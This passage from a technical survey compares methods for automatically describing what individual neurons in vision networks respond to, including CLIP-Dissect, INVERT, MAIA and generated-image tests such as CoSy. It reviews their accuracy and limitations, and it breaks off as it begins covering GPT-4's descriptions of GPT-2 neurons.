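The result is also less surprising because blurring removes only part of the information in a face, and the dataset still contained animal faces. Hernandez told MIT News that the networks trained on blurred images had never seen a human face, but some human faces escaped blurring. In 20 categories chosen because errors were likely, Yang and colleagues found about one missed face per 50 images.

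### Removing neurons that respond to text

For the third application, Hernandez and colleagues built a classifier with a known flaw and tried to repair it. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. Half of the images had the name of the correct class written in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to read the label instead of recognising the object. In the test images, the written label was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 80.8% for a network trained without the written labels.

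The researchers examined 1,024 neurons, 300 of which had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these 300 on its own and measured the effect on a validation set that, like the training set, had correct labels. They then removed the neurons cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least.

Removing 13 text neurons raised accuracy on the misleading test images by 4.9 points, to 63.7%. When the researchers ranked all neurons the same way, without using the descriptions, the gain was under one point, so the descriptions helped find the right neurons. But the researchers chose the number 13 by looking at the test results, which someone repairing a real classifier could not do. Using only the validation set, they would have removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

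Even the larger gain closes less than a quarter of the gap between the two networks. The order in which neurons were removed may partly explain this. Reading the label helps on the validation set, so the neurons that the network relied on most for reading would tend to be removed last.

### Errors and the need for human captions

MILAN's errors take several forms:

- **Wrong object.** It described a neuron that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes", after mistaking brass instruments for noodles.
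- **Vague description.** A neuron for sea life became "similar color patterns".
- **Context instead of the marked region.** A neuron for crowds became "athletes". The mask marked the spectators, but the images also showed the sport.
- **Missing part.** For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. A reader would take this polysemantic neuron for a simple dog detector.
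- **Repetition.** One description began with "sewer cover" and then repeated "text on a sign" until it reached the length limit. Fauzulhaq and colleagues got "roofs and roofs" from their retrained version.

Many of these errors are consistent with a captioning model trained on too few examples. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) criticises the human descriptions for covering only 4% of the transformer's feed-forward neurons. This is not a serious problem in itself, since MILAN is meant to describe the rest automatically.

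The narrow range of images is a bigger limitation. Every network in the transfer tests was trained on ImageNet or Places365, so the tests provide little evidence about how MILAN would perform on medical scans or satellite images. Researchers might have to collect new descriptions for those, perhaps from specialists who charge far more than 8 cents a sentence. Both *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) and *CoSy* (2024) note that MILAN is hard to use for other tasks because it depends on MILANNOTATIONS. CLIP-Dissect avoids this by returning to a list of concepts.

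## CLIP-Dissect: matching neurons to a list of concepts

CLIP-Dissect compares how strongly a neuron activates on each image with how well each word on a list fits that image, and picks the word whose fit best matches the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as the list. To test for another concept, a user only has to add it to a text file.

### From images and words to a label

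The method relies on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model with one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that turns texts into vectors in the same space. CLIP learns from batches of captioned images to make each image's vector similar to that of its own caption and different from those of the other captions in the batch. After training, the similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector indicates how well the text fits the image. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, by choosing the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

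CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. It runs the probe images and the concepts through CLIP. This gives a matrix P with a row for each image and a column for each concept. The entry for image i and concept j is Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ, where Iᵢ and Tⱼ are the vectors of the image and the text.
2. It runs the same images through the subject model and records the neuron's activations. For a convolutional neuron, it averages each activation map into one number. The result is a vector q with one activation per image.
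3. It compares q with every column of P and gives the neuron the concept whose column matches best.

CLIP-Dissect is fast because the matrix P is the same for every neuron. On one graphics processor, it labeled the 3,904 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection over four hours and Compositional Explanations over 14 hours.

### Four similarity functions

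Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways to compare q with a column of P:

- **Cosine similarity** is the product of the two vectors divided by their lengths, or (Pₘ · q) ÷ (‖Pₘ‖ ‖q‖), where Pₘ is the column for concept m.
- **Rank reorder** rearranges the neuron's activations into the order in which CLIP ranks the images for the concept. If q′ is the rearranged vector, the score is −‖q′ − q‖, which is highest when CLIP and the neuron rank the images identically.
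- **WPMI** is the weighted PMI that MILAN uses, but with both probabilities computed from CLIP. It considers only the 28 images that activate the neuron most.
- **SoftWPMI** uses the top 100 images and gives each a probability of belonging to the neuron's top set.

Cosine similarity does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Suppose 100 images have an activation of 2 and 49,900 have an activation of 0.1. If a concept fits all the images equally well, the top 100 contribute 200 to the dot product and the rest contribute 4,990, so the label depends mainly on images that provide little information about the neuron.

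For the other two scores, CLIP's similarities have to become probabilities. The method scales each row of P and applies a softmax, which makes the values positive and makes them add up to 1 across the list. This gives p(t | x), the probability that CLIP would choose concept t for image x. SoftWPMI is then

score = Σ log(1 + w(x)[p(t | x) − 1]) − λ log p(t)

where the sum runs over the images and w(x) is the probability that image x belongs to the top set. Oikarinen and Weng set w(x) by rank, from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth and 0 for all others. They estimated p(t), which penalises generic concepts as in MILAN, by averaging over the neurons in the layer, and set λ to 1.

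Suppose three images belong to a neuron's top set with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0. The factor for each image is the expression inside the first logarithm:

| w(x) | Concept A: p(t \| x) | Factor | Concept B: p(t \| x) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product | | 0.64 | | 0.14 |

If p(t) is the same for both concepts, A scores higher. The third image fits B much better, but it has no effect because it is not in the top set. B could still score higher if its p(t) were more than 4.6 times smaller than A's.

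The weights also limit the effect of one unusual image. A single top image with p(t | x) near 0 brings the whole WPMI product close to 0, whereas in SoftWPMI an image with a weight of 0.97 multiplies the product by at least 0.03.

### Testing the method on output neurons

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet because output neurons, unlike hidden neurons, have known correct labels. For example, the "sea lion" output is trained to activate on sea lions, so its correct label is "sea lion".

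In the first test, the list consisted of the 1,000 class names. The table shows how often each similarity function chose exactly the right one:

| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

The researchers tuned WPMI's settings on ResNet-50's output neurons, so its reported accuracy may be a little too high. That could not explain the gap between cosine similarity and the other similarity functions.

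The second test used lists that might not include the class name. A separate language model measured how similar each label was to the right answer, with 1 for identical meaning:

| Method | Probe images | List | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden concepts | 0.30 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | None | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden concepts | 0.42 |
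| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.37 |

The choice of words in the concept list mattered much more than the list's length. Expanding the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words raised the similarity by 0.11, and switching to the class names raised it by another 0.45.

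The comparison with the older methods is somewhat unfair, because output neurons have no activation maps and Broden lacks the ImageNet labels. A test on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 was fairer. Both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection used Broden's images and concepts, and the researchers counted only the 267 output neurons whose class name was among those concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the pixel labels.

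CLIP-Dissect can identify a neuron's concept even when no probe image shows it. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but using its images as probes, the method still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably, the neurons and CLIP responded to the same slight resemblances between the probe images and the missing animals.

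### What this says about hidden neurons

The 95% accuracy was measured on output neurons, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for hidden neurons. Training ties each output neuron to one named class, and the concept list used in the test included that name. A hidden neuron may respond to something that has no short name, or to several things.

For a more direct test, two raters judged the descriptions of 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For each neuron, they saw the ten images that activated it most and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the description matched. The average score was 0.655, counting "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. *CLIP-Dissect* reports this as a good match for 65.5% of neurons, but 31% "yes" and 69% "maybe" would give the same average. The first layer scored highest, at about 0.81 in both networks. The lowest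 score was 0.41, for a later layer of ResNet-18.

In a larger study, crowd workers rated their agreement with the descriptions at an average of 3.57 out of 5. Descriptions chosen at random from the list averaged 2.61, so the workers were fairly generous.

Ratings of the top images also cannot show that a description is too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that activates on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" fits its top images as well as "pet" does. Descriptions also fit less well at weaker activations. Even for the neurons that CLIP-Dissect described best, images sampled from the top 1% or 5% were often only slightly related to the description.

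Another test measured how well the descriptions explain the network's decisions. For each image, the researchers found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, then tried to guess that class from the neuron's description alone. They guessed correctly for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect, 3.4% with Network Dissection and 2.3% with MILAN. Low figures are expected because the neuron need not represent the class itself.

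In early layers, CLIP-Dissect often assigns concepts that are too high-level. It described a neuron that probably detects stripes as "zebra", and one that probably detects blue as "underwater". For a neuron that activates on white backgrounds, its description left out the background. This is likely because the method averages a neuron's activations over the image, which discards their location, while CLIP scores the whole image. If most of the striped images show zebras, "zebra" fits them as well as "stripes" does. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network's first layer recognises animals.

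A low similarity score is some indication that a description is bad. Neurons with a SoftWPMI above 0.16 had an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the others. However, the researchers chose this cutoff using the same ratings.

### INVERT: combining image labels

INVERT goes back to labelled images, but it needs only labels for whole images, not outlines. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, score a concept by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC):

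AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation ÷ all pairs of one image with the concept and one without

Suppose two images with the concept have activations of 5 and 2, and three without it have activations of 3, 1 and 0. The 5 is higher than all three, and the 2 is higher than two of them. The image with the concept therefore has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Like Compositional Explanations, INVERT searches for combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

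INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection, which had to use rectangular boxes instead of outlines on these classifiers. The methods were nearly equal on two segmentation networks, which suit Network Dissection better (99% against 95% on one, and 95% for both on the other).

AUC tends to favour narrow concepts. For neuron 88 in ResNet-18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required coverage of at least 1%, they got a broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82. Oikarinen and colleagues list AUC among the measures that fail their basic checks. One check removes half of a concept's labels at random. If the concept is rare, the images that keep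 the label still rank above nearly all others, so the AUC hardly changes.

INVERT also reports whether a neuron's activations on images of a concept differ significantly from its activations on other images. This test is a weak safeguard when the label is the best match among many concepts. Bykov and colleagues used 1,473 ImageNet concepts, and about 74 of these would pass at the 0.05 level by chance for a neuron unrelated to all of them.

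The dependence on labels can also hide what a neuron does, because INVERT can't identify a concept that nobody has thought to label. It first labelled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". The researchers suspected that such networks rely on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, which confirmed their suspicion.

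### FALCON and contrasting images

The "zebra" mistake suggests another remedy, which is to look at similar images that do not activate the neuron. If other zebras leave it inactive, "zebra" is probably wrong. FALCON, which Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, does this in three steps:

1. It crops the top images to the region that matters for the neuron, and uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in a very large collection.
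2. It scores every word in those captions. For each image, it takes the highest similarity of any caption that contains the word, or 0 if none does, and averages these values across the images.
3. It finds images that resemble the top images in every other respect but activate the neuron weakly, and discards the words that describe them.

For one neuron, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog". The remaining words describe the komondor, a breed with a corded coat.

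In a study of 115 neurons, people preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time, MILAN's 13% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The comparison favoured FALCON because people had to choose the words that fitted the top images but not the contrasting ones.

FALCON describes few neurons individually. Only about 20% had more than ten images above the activation threshold, and some of those still had no visible common theme. Kalibhat and colleagues found that pairs of neurons were often easier to interpret. One neuron responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and coral. Images that strongly activated both showed only morel textures, as superposition would predict.

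Discarding whole words is a crude way to use the contrast. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, subtract the shared content from the CLIP vectors instead. For a top image with vector u and its contrasting image with vector v, both of length 1, they compute

u − γ(u · v)v

and then average the results, giving more weight to stronger activations. The label is the concept whose vector fits this average best. As a simplified example, let the first coordinate stand for "web" and the second for "spider", with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" fits better. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), so "web" wins. The method did correct "spider" to "spider web" for a real SAE feature.

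The subtraction can also remove too much. For an elephant feature, the contrasting images showed other animals, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 brought back "African elephant". On skin images, the top and contrasting images were so alike that the full subtraction lowered the correlation between labels and activations to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect.

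### Linear Explanations: weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, question the focus on a neuron's most activating images, which their own CLIP-Dissect shares. They removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss. The 100 most activating images out of 50,000 accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, even though each had about 7.6 times the effect of an average image.

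Their alternative predicts the activation on every image as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁p(c₁ | x) + w₂p(c₂ | x) + …

Here p(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, obtained from labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression first sets most concept weights to zero, leaving a short list of promising concepts. A search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the prediction.

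For neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, the largest weights were 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". The neuron also responds to dogs at lower activations, but methods that use only the top images missed this.

To score the descriptions, a different SigLIP model predicted activations on new images. The table shows the average correlation with the true activations:

| Subject model | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, from labels | Linear, from SigLIP |
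|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The linear method had an advantage because it used several concepts with fitted weights, while the others used a single phrase. Using SigLIP on both sides could also have helped it, although it still did better with a simulator from another model family.

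Even the better scores are modest. A correlation of 0.38 means that the predictions explain about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the true activations in ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, the linear descriptions scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect's scored 0.02.

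The best method depends on the test. Bouanani and colleagues compared methods on 200 units in each of four models, two of them SAEs. On images generated from the labels, the units reached an average of 41% of their maximum activation with contrastive projection, 38% with CLIP-Dissect and 37% with Linear Explanations. On real images, Linear Explanations had the highest correlation (0.28, compared with 0.24 for the other two). This makes sense because Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, while the other two start from the top images.

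### Adding concepts to the list

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extend the fixed list separately for each neuron. It starts with ten ImageNet class names and their scores. In each of ten rounds, the language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. This changed one neuron's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". In a final step, LINE proposes a more general concept, such as "physical exercise", based on the three highest-scoring ones.

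On average, about 25% of the concepts that LINE found were missing from predefined lists. LINE also beat CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on *CoSy*, a benchmark that tests descriptions with generated images. This is partly because LINE chooses its concepts by how strongly generated images activate the neuron. On real images, the correlation between ResNet-50 activations and how well the label fitted each image was only 0.08 with LINE, compared with 0.03 with CLIP-Dissect.

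## Testing descriptions of vision neurons with generated images

If a neuron responds to spider webs, new pictures of spider webs should activate it. Text-to-image models can generate images from almost any phrase, so researchers can test a description without finding or labeling photographs. They generate images from the description, run them through the subject model, and check whether the neuron activates more strongly than on control images. This tests the description on new images, whereas rating the exemplars only tests whether it fits images that were available when it was written.

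### How CoSy scores a description

*CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis", turned this idea into a standard test with three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, draws 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. For networks trained on scenes, the prompt is just "photo of" and the description.
2. The subject model processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation images. CoSy averages each activation map into one number.
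3. Two measures compare the activations on the generated images with those on the control images.

The first measure is the AUC, as in INVERT, but here it is the share of generated–control pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

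Suppose three control images have activations of 0, 1 and 2, and two generated images have activations of 0.5 and 5.5. The generated image has the higher activation in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. The generated images have a mean of 3, and the control images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the MAD is 2. If the 5.5 were 55.5, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would be 27. The AUC measures how consistently the generated images activate the neuron more than the control images do, while the MAD measures how much more they activate it on average and is sensitive to outliers.

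The researchers checked the test on output neurons, where the right description is known. In four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 (chance is 0.5). The output neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated images of their class than to real ones, and the generator's random seed hardly affected the scores. These checks only show that the test works for things that are easy to name and draw, such as coffee mugs. Many hidden neurons respond to colours, textures or shapes that are hard to name and hard to draw.

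### How four methods ranked

CoSy's main comparison covers 50 random neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets:

| Subject model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
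| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks, but it chooses its descriptions by AUC, which gives it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five of the six networks. With only 50 neurons per network, a gap as small as 0.95 versus 0.96 could easily be due to chance.

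MILAN's scores are close to chance, partly because it produced phrases that are hard to draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". The researchers argue that such phrases are also poor descriptions, since people should be able to understand a description. This criticism is fair for "nothing", but people understand "white areas", and it could be the right description of a neuron. The test cannot distinguish a wrong description from a correct one that the generator draws badly.

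The researchers also compared the methods across the layers of ResNet-18, adding FALCON for layers 2 to 4. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored well throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs near 0.5. All four did worse in early layers, where they tended to name complex objects when describing neurons that detect simple patterns.

FALCON normally filters out most neurons, and would have kept only 7 in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. The researchers turned the filters off to test random neurons, which put FALCON at a disadvantage. But it also scored lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the 27 neurons that passed the filters.

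### Choosing between candidate descriptions

Generated images can also help to write descriptions, as in Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect. A captioning model first describes each of a neuron's most activating images, including crops of the active regions. GPT-3.5 then proposes five descriptions of what the captions have in common. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each proposal, and the method chooses a proposal based on how highly its images rank by activation and how closely they resemble the neuron's most activating images.

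Crowd workers compared Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions of 800 neurons in ResNet-50 with those of three older methods. They chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best 51% of the time, CLIP-Dissect's 23%, and MILAN's and Network Dissection's 13% each.

The generated images improved the descriptions' ratings only slightly. In a separate test on 200 neurons, workers gave GPT-3.5's first proposal an average rating of 3.84 out of 5, and the one selected using the generated images 3.97. In the first layer, there was no difference. However, the workers saw only the ten most activating images. If all ten show dogs on grass, "dog" and "grass" both fit, and a worker has no reason to prefer the one that generated images would support.

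A more serious limitation is that the method always picks a winner, even if none of the five proposals is any good.

### MAIA: running experiments on a neuron

Describe-and-Dissect generates images once, after the proposals are fixed. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) can use the results of one test to design the next. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built it from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that writes short Python programs to call a set of tools. A typical investigation goes like this:

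1. MAIA retrieves the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted.
2. It forms a guess and writes prompts to test it, and Stable Diffusion draws the images. In one experiment, MAIA tested a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the wearer mattered.
3. The subject model processes the new images. MAIA receives the neuron's highest activation on each one and a copy that highlights the active region.
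4. MAIA can also have an image-editing model change one part of a picture. Its instructions give the example of a dog standing on grass, which the editor replaces with a cat. If the activation falls, the neuron probably responds to something about the dog. If it stays the same, the cause may be the grass or something that cats and dogs share.
5. MAIA logs the results, revises its guess and continues until it is ready to write a description and a short label.

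MAIA can misread images in favor of what it expects, as human researchers can. It can therefore have a new instance of GPT-4V, with no information about the earlier experiments, describe the images or what they have in common.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. Human experts also described a quarter of these neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each description from MAIA, MILAN and the experts into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, giving a shared pool of 42 prompts per neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least, and DALL-E 3 generated the images.

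The shared pool can reveal that a description is incomplete. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method mentions only trains. If another method mentions dogs, the pool will contain dog prompts. GPT-4 may then choose some of them as unrelated to "trains", and the high activations will expose the omission. The test will probably not detect the omission if no method mentions dogs.

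On all three networks, images matched to MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more than images matched to MILAN's, and often about as much as images matched to the experts' descriptions.

### Artificial neurons with known answers

Real hidden neurons have no known correct descriptions to check against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial ones. Each uses an object detector and a segmentation model to find whatever a given phrase names, and its activation is the detector's confidence that the thing is present. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

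Crowd workers saw the true phrase and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched better:

| Comparison | How often workers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA or human experts | 53% |
| Human experts or MILAN | 83% |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN and about as good as the experts, who described only a quarter of the neurons. The published margins of error, at most 0.1 percentage points, probably understate the uncertainty, because margins that small would require around a million judgments or more. The artificial neurons are easier to describe than many real ones, because each was built from a short phrase that the detector could recognise.

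### What the experiments add

When Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either the real exemplars or the ability to generate images, MAIA's descriptions became less accurate but remained useful. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 made the descriptions more accurate, so image quality was one of the limits on their accuracy.

A practical task provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds, each shown mostly against one kind of background, then tested it on images with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier using only these 22 neurons correctly classified 83.7% of the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When GPT-4V chose neurons from the exemplars alone, without experiments, accuracy was 69.0%. The same model did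 much better when it could run experiments, although this was one task on one network.

MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or favoured its first guess. The image tools also made mistakes, such as drawing a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. To reduce such errors, MAIA is instructed to ask for replacements instead of removals. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses the approach, with a version of MAIA that runs on local models and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

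### Discarding descriptions that fail

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, address the problem that most methods describe every neuron, whether or not a good description exists. Their method, SIEVE, can reject both neurons and descriptions:

1. **Select.** SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median. It keeps the neuron only if the ratio is above 10, which means that some images activate it far more than a typical image does.
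2. **Hypothesize.** It takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the active regions and groups similar crops. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting concepts from a list, so a polysemantic neuron can get several descriptions.
3. **Verify.** A text-to-image model draws each concept. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. SIEVE discards concepts whose rate is below the average.

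For one neuron in ResNet-18, CLIP proposed the descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from them activated the neuron at rates of 26% and 98%, respectively, so only the second description was kept.

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for SIEVE, 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 51% for Describe-and-Dissect and 46% for MILAN. Much of SIEVE's lead comes from its last step, filtering, without which its average was 73%. Filtering can raise the average without improving any description. If four descriptions have rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the average is 55%, and discarding the two below 55% raises it to 85%.

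Ji and colleagues do not make clear whether they filtered the other methods' descriptions in the same way. If they did not, the comparison favours SIEVE. If they did, the other methods' rates are also too high, which might explain why MILAN reached 46% here, whereas in CoSy the images generated from its descriptions activated neurons in the same layer of a ResNet-50 no more than control images did.

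SIEVE's descriptions of output neurons were hardly closer to the class names than CLIP-Dissect's when both used the same word list (average similarity 0.455 versus 0.446). SIEVE's main benefit is therefore that it leaves out doubtful descriptions, which is more useful to someone who wants a few reliable descriptions than to someone who needs to cover a whole network.

### Neurons in the macaque visual cortex

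*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to models of biological neurons. It used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the recorded responses of individual neurons in macaques. For each neuron, a language model summarised captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses, out of 1.2 million. An image generator then drew new images from the summary, and the researchers rotated, resized and shifted them to suit the neuron. For 96.1% of 205 neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, the best of these images had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images with the same adjustments reached this level for only 8.8% of the neurons. The gap shows that the descriptions captured something real about the digital twins, but the researchers did not show the generated images to any animals. They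 also left out the 48% of recorded V4 neurons that the twins predicted poorly. The 95th percentile is also a fairly low threshold, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million natural images exceed it.

### What a strong response leaves open

All these tests rely on the generator to draw what the description says and add nothing else that affects the neuron. If the generator leaves something out, a good description looks bad, as may have happened with MILAN's "white areas". The risk is greater for unusual kinds of images. SIEVE's activation rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

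A description with extra content can score well even when it is wrong. CLIP-Dissect described a neuron that probably detects stripes as "zebra". Generated zebras would activate this neuron strongly because they have stripes, so they would appear to confirm the wrong description. High scores in early layers are therefore weak evidence that a description is right. MAIA's edits are a better test here, because MAIA could replace the zebra with a plain horse or put the stripes on a shirt.

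Even with perfect images, a second problem would remain. A description can score well even if the neuron also responds to many things it leaves out. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, but its description is "komondor", a single breed. About 12% of ImageNet's validation images belong to dog classes. The generated komondors would activate the neuron more strongly than the other 88% of control images and about half of the dog images, giving an AUC of 0.94. That is as high as the averages of the best methods in CoSy. Leaving out a rare concept lowers the AUC even less. If a neuron responds to dogs and cupcakes, and one control image in 1,000 shows a cupcake, describing the neuron as "dog" lowers the AUC by at most 0.001.

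Generated images are better at exposing descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs and the description is "animal", generated birds and fish should leave it inactive. Ratings of the exemplars would not reveal this fault. But if the generator mostly draws dogs, "animal" will pass the test.

Researchers have to look at images that the description does not cover to find out what else activates a neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether each description fitted real images drawn from the whole dataset, and estimated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations. Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of a neuron's activations, had the best overall results on two vision networks, ahead of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect.

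## How GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2

A text neuron activates on individual tokens, often a single word in a sentence, so an explainer needs input that identifies those tokens. In May 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from lists that paired each token with the neuron's activation on it.

### From activations to a phrase

The prompt begins by describing a neuron as something that looks for a particular thing in a short document. It then instructs GPT-4 to summarize in one sentence what the neuron looks for, without listing example words. Three worked examples follow, each with two short texts, the activations on them and a finished description, such as "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". The prompt ends with the excerpts for the neuron being described and the words "this neuron activates for", which GPT-4 completes.

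Activations vary in size from neuron to neuron, so OpenAI converted them to a common scale from 0 to 10:

scaled activation = 10 × activation ÷ highest activation in the neuron's excerpts

It rounded the results down to whole numbers and replaced negative ones with 0.

Suppose a neuron activates on words about stopping, but only where the text negates them. Its highest activation is 5.2, and its excerpts include the phrases "won't stop singing" and "nothing could halt the march":

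| Token | Activation | Value in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| won | 0.2 | 0 |
| 't | 0.0 | 0 |
| stop | 5.2 | 10 |
| singing | 0.6 | 1 |
| nothing | −0.1 | 0 |
| could | 0.1 | 0 |
| halt | 3.7 | 7 |
| the | −0.2 | 0 |
| march | 0.0 | 0 |

GPT-4 receives the first and last columns. It might output "words related to stopping or preventing something", which identifies the right words but leaves out the negation.

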